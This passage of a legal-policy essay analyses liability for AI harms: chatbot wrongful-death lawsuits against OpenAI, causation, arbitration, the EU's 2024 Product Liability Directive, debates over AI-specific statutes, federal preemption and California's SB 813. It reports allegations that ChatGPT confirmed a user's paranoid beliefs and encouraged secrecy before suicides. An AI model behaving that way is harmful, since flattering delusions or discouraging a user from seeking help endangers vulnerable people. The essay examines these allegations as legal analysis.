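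A related federal lawsuit concerns Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself in Connecticut in August 2025, after ChatGPT allegedly confirmed his belief that people were plotting against him. In April 2026 Judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss or pause the suit (Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026)). Courthouse News reports that Seeborg accused OpenAI of "repeatedly" misstating the law. That law concerns when a federal court should wait for a state court, so the ruling doesn't indicate whether ChatGPT was defective or OpenAI careless.

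### Can a design cause a suicide?

Causation may be the hardest thing for the families to prove. Courts used to treat suicide as a free act that broke the chain of causation, and many still do unless the defendant had a special responsibility for the person or drove them to an uncontrollable impulse. Other courts ask whether the suicide was foreseeable. OpenAI would struggle to argue that suicide among its users is unforeseeable in general, since it has estimated how many of them show signs of suicidal planning each week.

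Even if suicide was foreseeable, the family has to show that the defect helped cause the death. In California, a defendant's conduct must be a "substantial factor" in the harm. It needn't be the only or main cause, but it isn't a substantial factor if the same harm would have happened without it.

OpenAI denies that ChatGPT was to blame for Adam Raine's death. In its reply to the Raines, it argued that Adam had told ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts going back several years, and that the chatbot had directed him more than 100 times to seek help, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025).

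The hundred referrals help OpenAI less than they seem to, because they show that ChatGPT repeatedly detected the danger, and a jury may ask why it continued the conversation. Adam's history isn't a complete defence either, because a company that injures an unusually vulnerable person is still liable for the injury. But his history does make it more likely that he would have died even if he hadn't used ChatGPT.

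The Mathias Habib case, one of those filed in October, would test the opposite situation. His family's lawyers say he was a healthy 15-year-old with no history of mental illness, and that police found no family or emotional cause for his death (Tech Justice Law's October press release). If they are right, OpenAI can't point to an earlier illness, though it could still argue that he had troubles nobody knew about.

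Statistics won't prove these cases. In the example of the chatbot with 10 million users, there would be about 905 suicides a year, five of them because of the chatbot. For a user picked at random from the 905, the probability that the chatbot was responsible is

5 / 905 ≈ 0.6%.

A claimant in a civil case has to show a more than 50% probability that the defendant caused the harm. If population figures were the only evidence, a company could therefore be negligent under Hand's formula and still win every case.

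Chatbot cases have better evidence of causation than chemical-exposure cases. Someone who gets cancer after exposure to a chemical has no record of what it did in his body, but there may be a complete record of a user's conversations with a chatbot. If the record shows that the user was hesitating and the chatbot talked him out of telling his parents, a jury could reasonably put the probability that the chatbot caused the harm far above 50%. The jury could reasonably decide the other way if the record shows that he had already made up his mind and got only information that was easy to find elsewhere. Courts will have to work through these records case by case, which is slow and expensive.

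### Terms of service and arbitration

OpenAI's terms send most disputes with American users to arbitration, which is private and has no jury. They also limit what the company has to pay. In its reply to the Raines, OpenAI said Adam had broken the terms, which forbid people under 18 from using ChatGPT without a parent's consent and forbid anyone from using it for self-harm.

These terms are a weaker barrier in injury cases than in disputes over a subscription. Minors can usually cancel their contracts. A contract generally can't excuse a seller from strict liability for physically injuring a consumer. California courts also tend not to hold relatives to an arbitration agreement that only the dead person accepted, at least when the relatives sue for their own loss. But an adult's estate may well have to arbitrate the claims that belong to it. Soelberg's mother had no agreement with OpenAI over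 her son's account, so it's hard to see how his acceptance of the terms could bind her estate.

Arbitration can still wear families down. In September 2025 a mother told a US Senate committee that Character.AI had tried to force her into arbitration and had said its liability was limited to $100. The company denied claiming that limit. An AI company's partners may not be able to force users into arbitration. In an antitrust case that didn't involve injuries, a judge refused to let Microsoft send ChatGPT users' claims to arbitration, according to Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed*. Microsoft is also a defendant in the San Francisco cases.

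### Europe's new Product Liability Directive

European Union legislation has answered several questions that American judges are still arguing about. Directive 2024/2853 replaces a product-liability directive from 1985 and applies to products that companies put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026. Like the old directive, it makes manufacturers strictly liable for defects.

| | 1985 directive | 2024 directive |
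|---|---|---|
| Software | Disputed | A product, whether sold on a disc or used online |
| Damage | Death, injury, and damage to private property above €500 | Also medically recognised psychological harm and loss of private data; no €500 threshold |
| Evidence | The claimant proves defect, damage and causation | The same, but courts can order disclosure and presume a defect or causation |
| Defects that arise after sale | Usually a defence for the manufacturer | No defence if they come from software, updates or missing updates within its control |
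| Limit on total liability | States could cap it at €70 million or more for identical items with the same defect | No cap |

A product is defective if it isn't as safe as people are entitled to expect, or as the law requires. Courts must consider foreseeable use, the needs of the product's intended users, and any ability to keep learning after sale. A company can't exclude this liability by contract, including through its terms of service. Free and open-source software is exempt if nobody supplies it as part of a business.

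The rules on evidence probably matter most for AI. Suppose a woman in the EU develops a psychosis that she blames on a chatbot. If she presents enough facts to make her claim plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, such as its safety tests, while protecting its trade secrets. If the company refuses, the court presumes the chatbot is defective.

The court must also presume a defect if she shows that the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm, or that it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. If the technology is so complex that proof would be excessively difficult, she only has to show that the product was likely defective or that the defect likely caused her illness. The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

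Because of the presumption about safety rules, a company that breaks one of the AI Act's safety requirements may find it much harder to defend itself against an injured customer, even if no regulator ever fines it. Postponing the duties for high-risk systems therefore also hurts claimants, most of whom can't rely on a breach of those duties until December 2027.

The EU directive treats software as a product, but its preamble says that information isn't one and gives the contents of e-books as an example. An Austrian newspaper column told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes, and a reader who followed the advice had a toxic reaction. In 2021 the EU's highest court held that the inaccurate advice didn't make the newspaper a defective product. An AI company could argue that its chatbot's bad medical advice is like the column's.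 The claimant would reply that software generated the advice and that the fault lies in how the software works. That argument seems better, since otherwise the directive would cover very little of what a chatbot does, but the court hasn't decided the point.

Courts will also have to work out when a chatbot came onto the market. Companies launched most of today's chatbots before December 2026 but keep changing them. The directive treats a substantially modified product as a new one. A completely new model might well count as a substantial modification, but a small update probably wouldn't.

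Member states have until 9 December to put the directive into national law, and it's unclear how many will meet the deadline. Germany's cabinet approved a bill in December 2025, more than a year after the directive was final. In a state that misses the deadline, a claimant can't enforce the directive directly against a company, but judges must interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as they can without rewriting that law.

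The Commission had planned a second law for cases that the product-liability directive doesn't cover. Its AI Liability Directive, proposed in September 2022, would have helped people who had to prove fault. Courts could have ordered disclosure about high-risk AI systems and sometimes presumed that a company's carelessness had caused the AI's output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it formally did so that October. A job applicant rejected by biased software has no physical injury, psychiatric illness or lost data, so the new product-liability rules don't cover her. She has to rely on discrimination law or her own country's rules about fault, and may have to find out for herself how the software ranked her.

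## Whether existing law makes new rules unnecessary

Courts and regulators are already applying law that predates AI to misleading claims, chatbot deaths and escaped agents. Some legal scholars think existing law should handle most such cases, and that special statutes for a new technology usually do more harm than good.

### The law of the horse

In 1996 the American judge Frank Easterbrook told a conference on internet law that its subject made about as much sense as a "law of the horse". Courts decide many cases about horse sales, racing, kicks and veterinary care, but Easterbrook thought that someone who studied only these cases would understand them less well than someone who studied contract, property and negligence law. He also expected legislators to make mistakes about a fast-changing technology they understood poorly.

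Dickinson, writing in the Harvard Journal on Legislation, applies similar reasoning to AI and thinks that legal change in response to technology should be "rare, modest, and general". In Dickinson's view, legislators can't gather the detailed knowledge they would need, big companies shape the rules, and agencies find their own rules too cumbersome to update. One example is a Mississippi law that requires social media platforms to check users' ages. The small network Bluesky stopped operating in the state, and Mastodon said it didn't have the means to comply.

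A 1932 case shows how well general law can cope with a new technology. The captains of two tugboats missed weather warnings because they had no working radios, and each tug lost a barge in a storm off New Jersey. No statute required radios, and few tug owners supplied them. Judge Learned Hand still held the owner liable, reasoning that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a precaution. By the same reasoning, an AI company can't escape liability just because its competitors skip the same safety tests.

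### Old discrimination law and hiring software

Two American cases show how far older law reaches into hiring software. iTutorGroup hired tutors in the United States to teach English online to students in China. In 2022 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces discrimination law, sued the company under a 1967 law against age discrimination. It alleged that iTutorGroup's software automatically rejected women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over. The company settled for $365,000, or about $1,800 for each of the 200 or so people the software had allegedly rejected. The case began because one of them applied again with a more recent birth date and got an interview.

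The defendant in *Mobley v. Workday* supplies software to employers. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's system and got none of them. One rejection arrived at 1:50 in the morning, less than an hour after he had applied. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin held that Workday could be liable as an agent of the employers if they had handed it part of their traditional job of rejecting candidates. In May 2025 she let other applicants aged 40 or over join the age claim. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminated.

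These cases support premise 5, but they also count against leaving new technology to judge-made law. Before the 1960s, most American employers could legally reject people for being too old. Mobley has a case because Congress passed statutes that were new and controversial at the time, and wrote them in technology-neutral terms.

Officials can also neglect an old law as easily as a new one. In April 2025 President Trump told federal agencies to give low priority to disparate-impact cases, in which a practice disadvantages a group and intent doesn't have to be proved. The EEOC then decided to close pending complaints that relied only on that theory. Job applicants can still sue on their own, but only if they suspect that software rejected them unfairly.

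### Lessig's reply

The law professor Lawrence Lessig answered Easterbrook in 1999, arguing that four things constrain what people do: law, social norms, prices and "architecture", meaning how the physical or digital world is built. A ban on selling pornography to children works reasonably well in a shop because the shopkeeper can see the customer. Website operators in the 1990s couldn't tell which visitors were children, so the same ban would have achieved little online unless the law also changed the software.

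Lessig suggested a browser that could signal to websites that its user was a child. California's law on age signals from phones uses much the same idea. A court deciding one family's lawsuit could hardly create such a system, because the system only works if phone makers and app developers use the same signal. But Lessig's argument doesn't justify every AI statute, since a ban on false advertising works for chatbots without any change to the software.

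Currie, Schlagwein and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking technology regulation in the age of AI risks*, argue that AI's opacity, autonomy and systemic risks have made Easterbrook's view obsolete. But one of their examples, a customer-service chatbot that becomes much riskier if people use it for mental-health advice, suggests it still holds. A statute that sorts chatbots by intended purpose could easily miss this risk, whereas courts applying negligence law consider which uses a company should have foreseen.

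Opacity is a better argument for new legislation, but that legislation need not regulate AI in advance. The EU's new product-liability directive, for example, deals with opacity by helping claimants get evidence. Systemic risk is the hardest of the three for general law to handle, because a lawsuit requires an identifiable victim and a defendant who can pay.

### Shavell's four conditions

In 1984 the economist Steven Shavell set out four considerations for choosing between liability after harm and safety regulation. Liability works better if companies know more about the risk than regulators do. Regulation works better if a company couldn't pay for all the harm it might cause, or if it would probably escape a lawsuit. Administrative cost, the fourth consideration, usually favours liability because courts only deal with cases where harm has occurred.

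Hand's formula can be extended to include two of these conditions. A company that cares only about money will take a precaution costing *B* if

*B* < *q* × *r* × min(*H*, *A*),

where *q* is the chance that victims sue and win, *r* is how much the precaution reduces the probability of harm, *H* is the size of the harm, and *A* is the most the company could pay.

| | False advertising | A death linked to a chatbot | A catastrophe |
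|---|---|---|---|
| Who knows the risk better? | The company | Mostly the company | The company knows its model; governments may know more about weapons |
| Could the company pay? | Usually | A large one could; a small app maker might not | No |
| Would victims sue and win? | Rarely, if each lost little | Some would, but causation is hard to prove | Possibly, but the company couldn't pay them all |
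| Which is cheaper to administer? | Liability, since few advertisements need a court | Depends on the rule; notices are cheap to check | Possibly regulation, since few companies build such models |

Suppose 500,000 people each pay $20 for a detector of AI-written text that doesn't work. Together they lose $10 million, but private lawsuits are very unlikely, because none of them would hire a lawyer over $20 and many companies' terms stop customers from suing as a group. A state attorney general can already sue on behalf of all of them under consumer-protection law. States need enough staff to bring such cases more than they need a statute on AI advertising.

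The case is less clear for a chatbot death. In the earlier example, making a chatbot refuse to discuss suicide methods cost $2 million a year and prevented one death, which regulators would value at about $13 million. If a court awarded that amount, the threat of a lawsuit would make the precaution worth its cost to the company only if the family had more than a 15% chance (2/13) of suing and winning. Some families will never learn that a chatbot was involved, which is a good reason for a statute to require simple precautions such as crisis referrals. Liability works well for questions such as how agreeable a chatbot should be, which companies understand better than legislators do.

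For catastrophes, the company's limited assets matter most. Suppose a $2 billion precaution would cut the chance of a $1 trillion disaster from 1% to 0.5%. It prevents an expected loss of

0.005 × $1,000 billion = $5 billion,

so it is well worth taking. But if the company could pay at most $50 billion, the precaution reduces its own expected liability by only

0.005 × $50 billion = $250 million.

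Even a company certain to lose in court would save money by skipping the precaution. The United States has long recognised this problem with nuclear power. The government licenses reactors in advance, and their owners must buy insurance and contribute to a shared pool that could pay about $16 billion after an accident.

Some existing law can act before a disaster, as the Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic showed. But officials must know about a danger to use such powers, and a lawsuit produces documents only after something has gone wrong. Shavell's conditions therefore favour new rules, although regulators' limited knowledge is a reason to prefer outside testing and disclosure to detailed instructions for building models.

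### How a new statute can help a lawsuit

Shavell thought societies should often use both liability and regulation. A statute can make older law more effective because, under negligence per se, breaking a safety statute can count against a company in court. Obeying one usually isn't a complete defence, since courts generally treat such statutes as a minimum, so even a very weak statute normally leaves the older duty of care in place.

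A statute that only requires companies to publish a document can also create evidence against them. California has required commercial websites to post a privacy policy since 2004, and the FTC has used companies' policies against them in deception cases since the late 1990s. A safety framework published under SB 53 could be used the same way. If a company promises a test in its framework and skips it, the state may be able to sue for deception as well as for breaking SB 53.

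The biggest thing a new law adds to existing law is often a right to sue. Illinois passed a law in 2008 that requires companies to get written consent before they collect fingerprints or face scans. People can claim $1,000 for a negligent violation without proving any other injury, which they would have struggled to do under general privacy law. Facebook paid $650 million to settle a case over software that recognised faces in photographs. In November 2021, months after a judge approved the settlement, it said it would shut the system down and delete the face data of more than a billion people. Facebook cited wider worries about the technology, but the lawsuit probably contributed to the decision.

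Texas had a similar law that only its attorney general could enforce, and the state didn't bring a case under it until 2022. For years the law looked like symbolic legislation, but it ended up costing Meta more, as the company settled the case for $1.4 billion.

### How a statute can take protection away

Congress passed a law in 1976 to protect patients from unsafe medical devices, after a contraceptive device called the Dalkon Shield had injured thousands of women. The law bars states from imposing safety requirements that differ from the federal ones. In 2008 the Supreme Court held that state negligence law counted as such a requirement, so the 1976 law prevented some patients from suing, including one whose catheter had burst during heart treatment.

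This is preemption, in which federal law displaces state law. In return, patients got a review on which the Food and Drug Administration spent about 1,200 hours for each device of that type. In 1996 the Court had let a patient sue over a pacemaker that went through a kind of review averaging about 20 hours. An AI law that blocked lawsuits but required only a published safety plan would give the public far less in return than the 1976 law did.

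A safe harbour can have the same effect by protecting companies that meet a stated standard. Suppose a company that leaves a danger in its product has a 10% chance of paying $10 million in damages, an expected cost of $1 million. A new statute adds a 4% chance of a $50,000 fine, worth $2,000, but its safe harbour halves the chance of paying damages. The company's expected cost drops to

$500,000 + $2,000 = $502,000.

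The legislature could truthfully announce a new penalty for unsafe AI even though it had nearly halved the financial incentive to make the product safe.

Texas's AI law, in force since January 2026, has a safe harbour for companies that follow a recognised risk-management framework, but it protects them only from claims under that law. Such a provision may make the new statute useless, but it can't leave people with less protection than they had before. A safe harbour or preemption clause can do that only if it also applies to older law.

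### Washington and the states

In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In December President Trump issued an executive order against "excessive" state rules. CBS News' *DOJ creates task force to challenge state AI regulations* reports that the Justice Department set up a task force the following month to fight such rules in court. The order itself doesn't cancel any state law. Only a court or Congress can do that, according to JD Supra's *Navigating the Emerging Federal-State AI Showdown*.

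The Justice Department targeted Colorado first. In April 2026 it joined xAI's lawsuit against the state's first AI act, and Assistant Attorney General Harmeet Dhillon accused such laws of forcing companies to "infect their products with woke DEI ideology" (Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026)). Colorado agreed not to enforce the act against xAI while the court considered the company's request to block it, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*. Legislators replaced the act in May, but the lawsuit can't be the only reason, because they had been arguing about the act for two years. *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reports that the administration was still singling out the repealed act in July.

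The Justice Department also backed xAI against a Minnesota ban on software that makes fake nude images of real people (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). xAI is challenging the ban on free speech grounds rather than preemption. In September a judge refused to suspend the ban, mainly because xAI hadn't sued until almost three months after it was signed, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* (2026). The ruling gives little indication of whether the ban is constitutional, and xAI has appealed.

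Congress has been considering narrower forms of preemption. In March the White House asked it to override state AI laws that impose "undue burdens" but to leave the states some authority (Biometric Update, *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*). Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, drafted a bill that would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). They introduced a revised version, the FRONTIER Act, in July. Trahan's office says they narrowed the preemption after seven weeks of feedback (Capitol Releases).

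The FRONTIER Act would stop states from creating new duties for AI developers on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports, according to the bill-tracking site PolicyRisk. SB 53 and the RAISE Act cover roughly these subjects. States could still enforce general laws, regulate how people use AI and protect children. So a bereaved family could probably still sue for negligence, and much of New York's chatbot law would have a good chance of surviving.

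In exchange, the bill would require the largest developers to undergo independent audits, which neither state law does, and would let the Commerce Department suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. As written, these provisions offer more protection than the bill would displace. But the department might not use its powers, and the states would no longer be free to fill the gap. The bill has been in committee since July, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), and will lapse unless Congress passes it before newly elected members take office in January.

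Senate negotiators have discussed a different bargain. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), it would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, while overriding state AI laws. How much this would help an injured person would depend on whether she could sue for a breach of that duty and whether the override covered ordinary negligence claims.

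Existing law may continue to govern much of AI simply because Congress can't agree on new rules. At a Federal Bar Association event in the autumn, the chief judge of the federal court in San Francisco asked whether Congress's "inability to pass laws" would leave judges to work out how to regulate AI (Law360's *Federal Bar Discussion Looks At Courts' Role In Regulating AI*).

### California's SB 813

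The March 2025 version of SB 813 would have weakened older law by creating a safe harbour. The attorney general would have approved private organisations to certify AI products. If a certified product injured someone, the company could have used the certificate as a defence unless its misconduct was intentional. The bill's sponsor, a group called Fathom, hoped to become one of the certifiers.

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) pointed out that if a certified chatbot encouraged someone to kill himself, his family couldn't have sued, even under SB 243. The committee also thought the bill's defence for certified products would discourage companies from looking for dangers in them, since knowing about the dangers could make the companies' misconduct look intentional. Certifiers competing for customers would have had a reason to lower their standards.

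The bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, agreed to replace the defence with a presumption that the developer of a certified product had taken due care, which a claimant could rebut with evidence. This protected developers much less than the defence would have, because someone suing for negligence already has to prove carelessness. Legislators then dropped the presumption when they rewrote the bill, as the successive summaries in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show.

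The governor signed the final version on 9 September 2026. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the text, which contains no liability shield. (The summary on the same page describes a state AI safety commission that legislators had dropped.) In a lawsuit over harm caused by AI, an audit done to a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the outcome. This clause changes little, because courts could already take a company's compliance with good standards into account, as California's trial lawyers had told the Judiciary Committee in 2025. The clause also doesn't require a good audit result, so a claimant might be able to use a bad audit against the company.

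SB 813 doesn't weaken existing law, but it constrains companies very little. The state has until 2028 to decide how auditors can qualify as "independent verification organizations", and the statute expressly doesn't require any company to hire one. The press release from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, calls it a "landmark law" and says it shows that California is "taking the lead on assessing AI's safety risks". Someone who read only the press release might well think that California now checks AI systems for danger.

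The law may still be a useful first step. In July 2026 the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) noted that California had not yet enacted any requirement for independent AI audits. SB 1119 introduced one for children's chatbots two months later, and those audits will be more useful if the state can tell competent auditors from bad ones. Until a law requires audits more widely, though, the companies with the most to hide can decline them.
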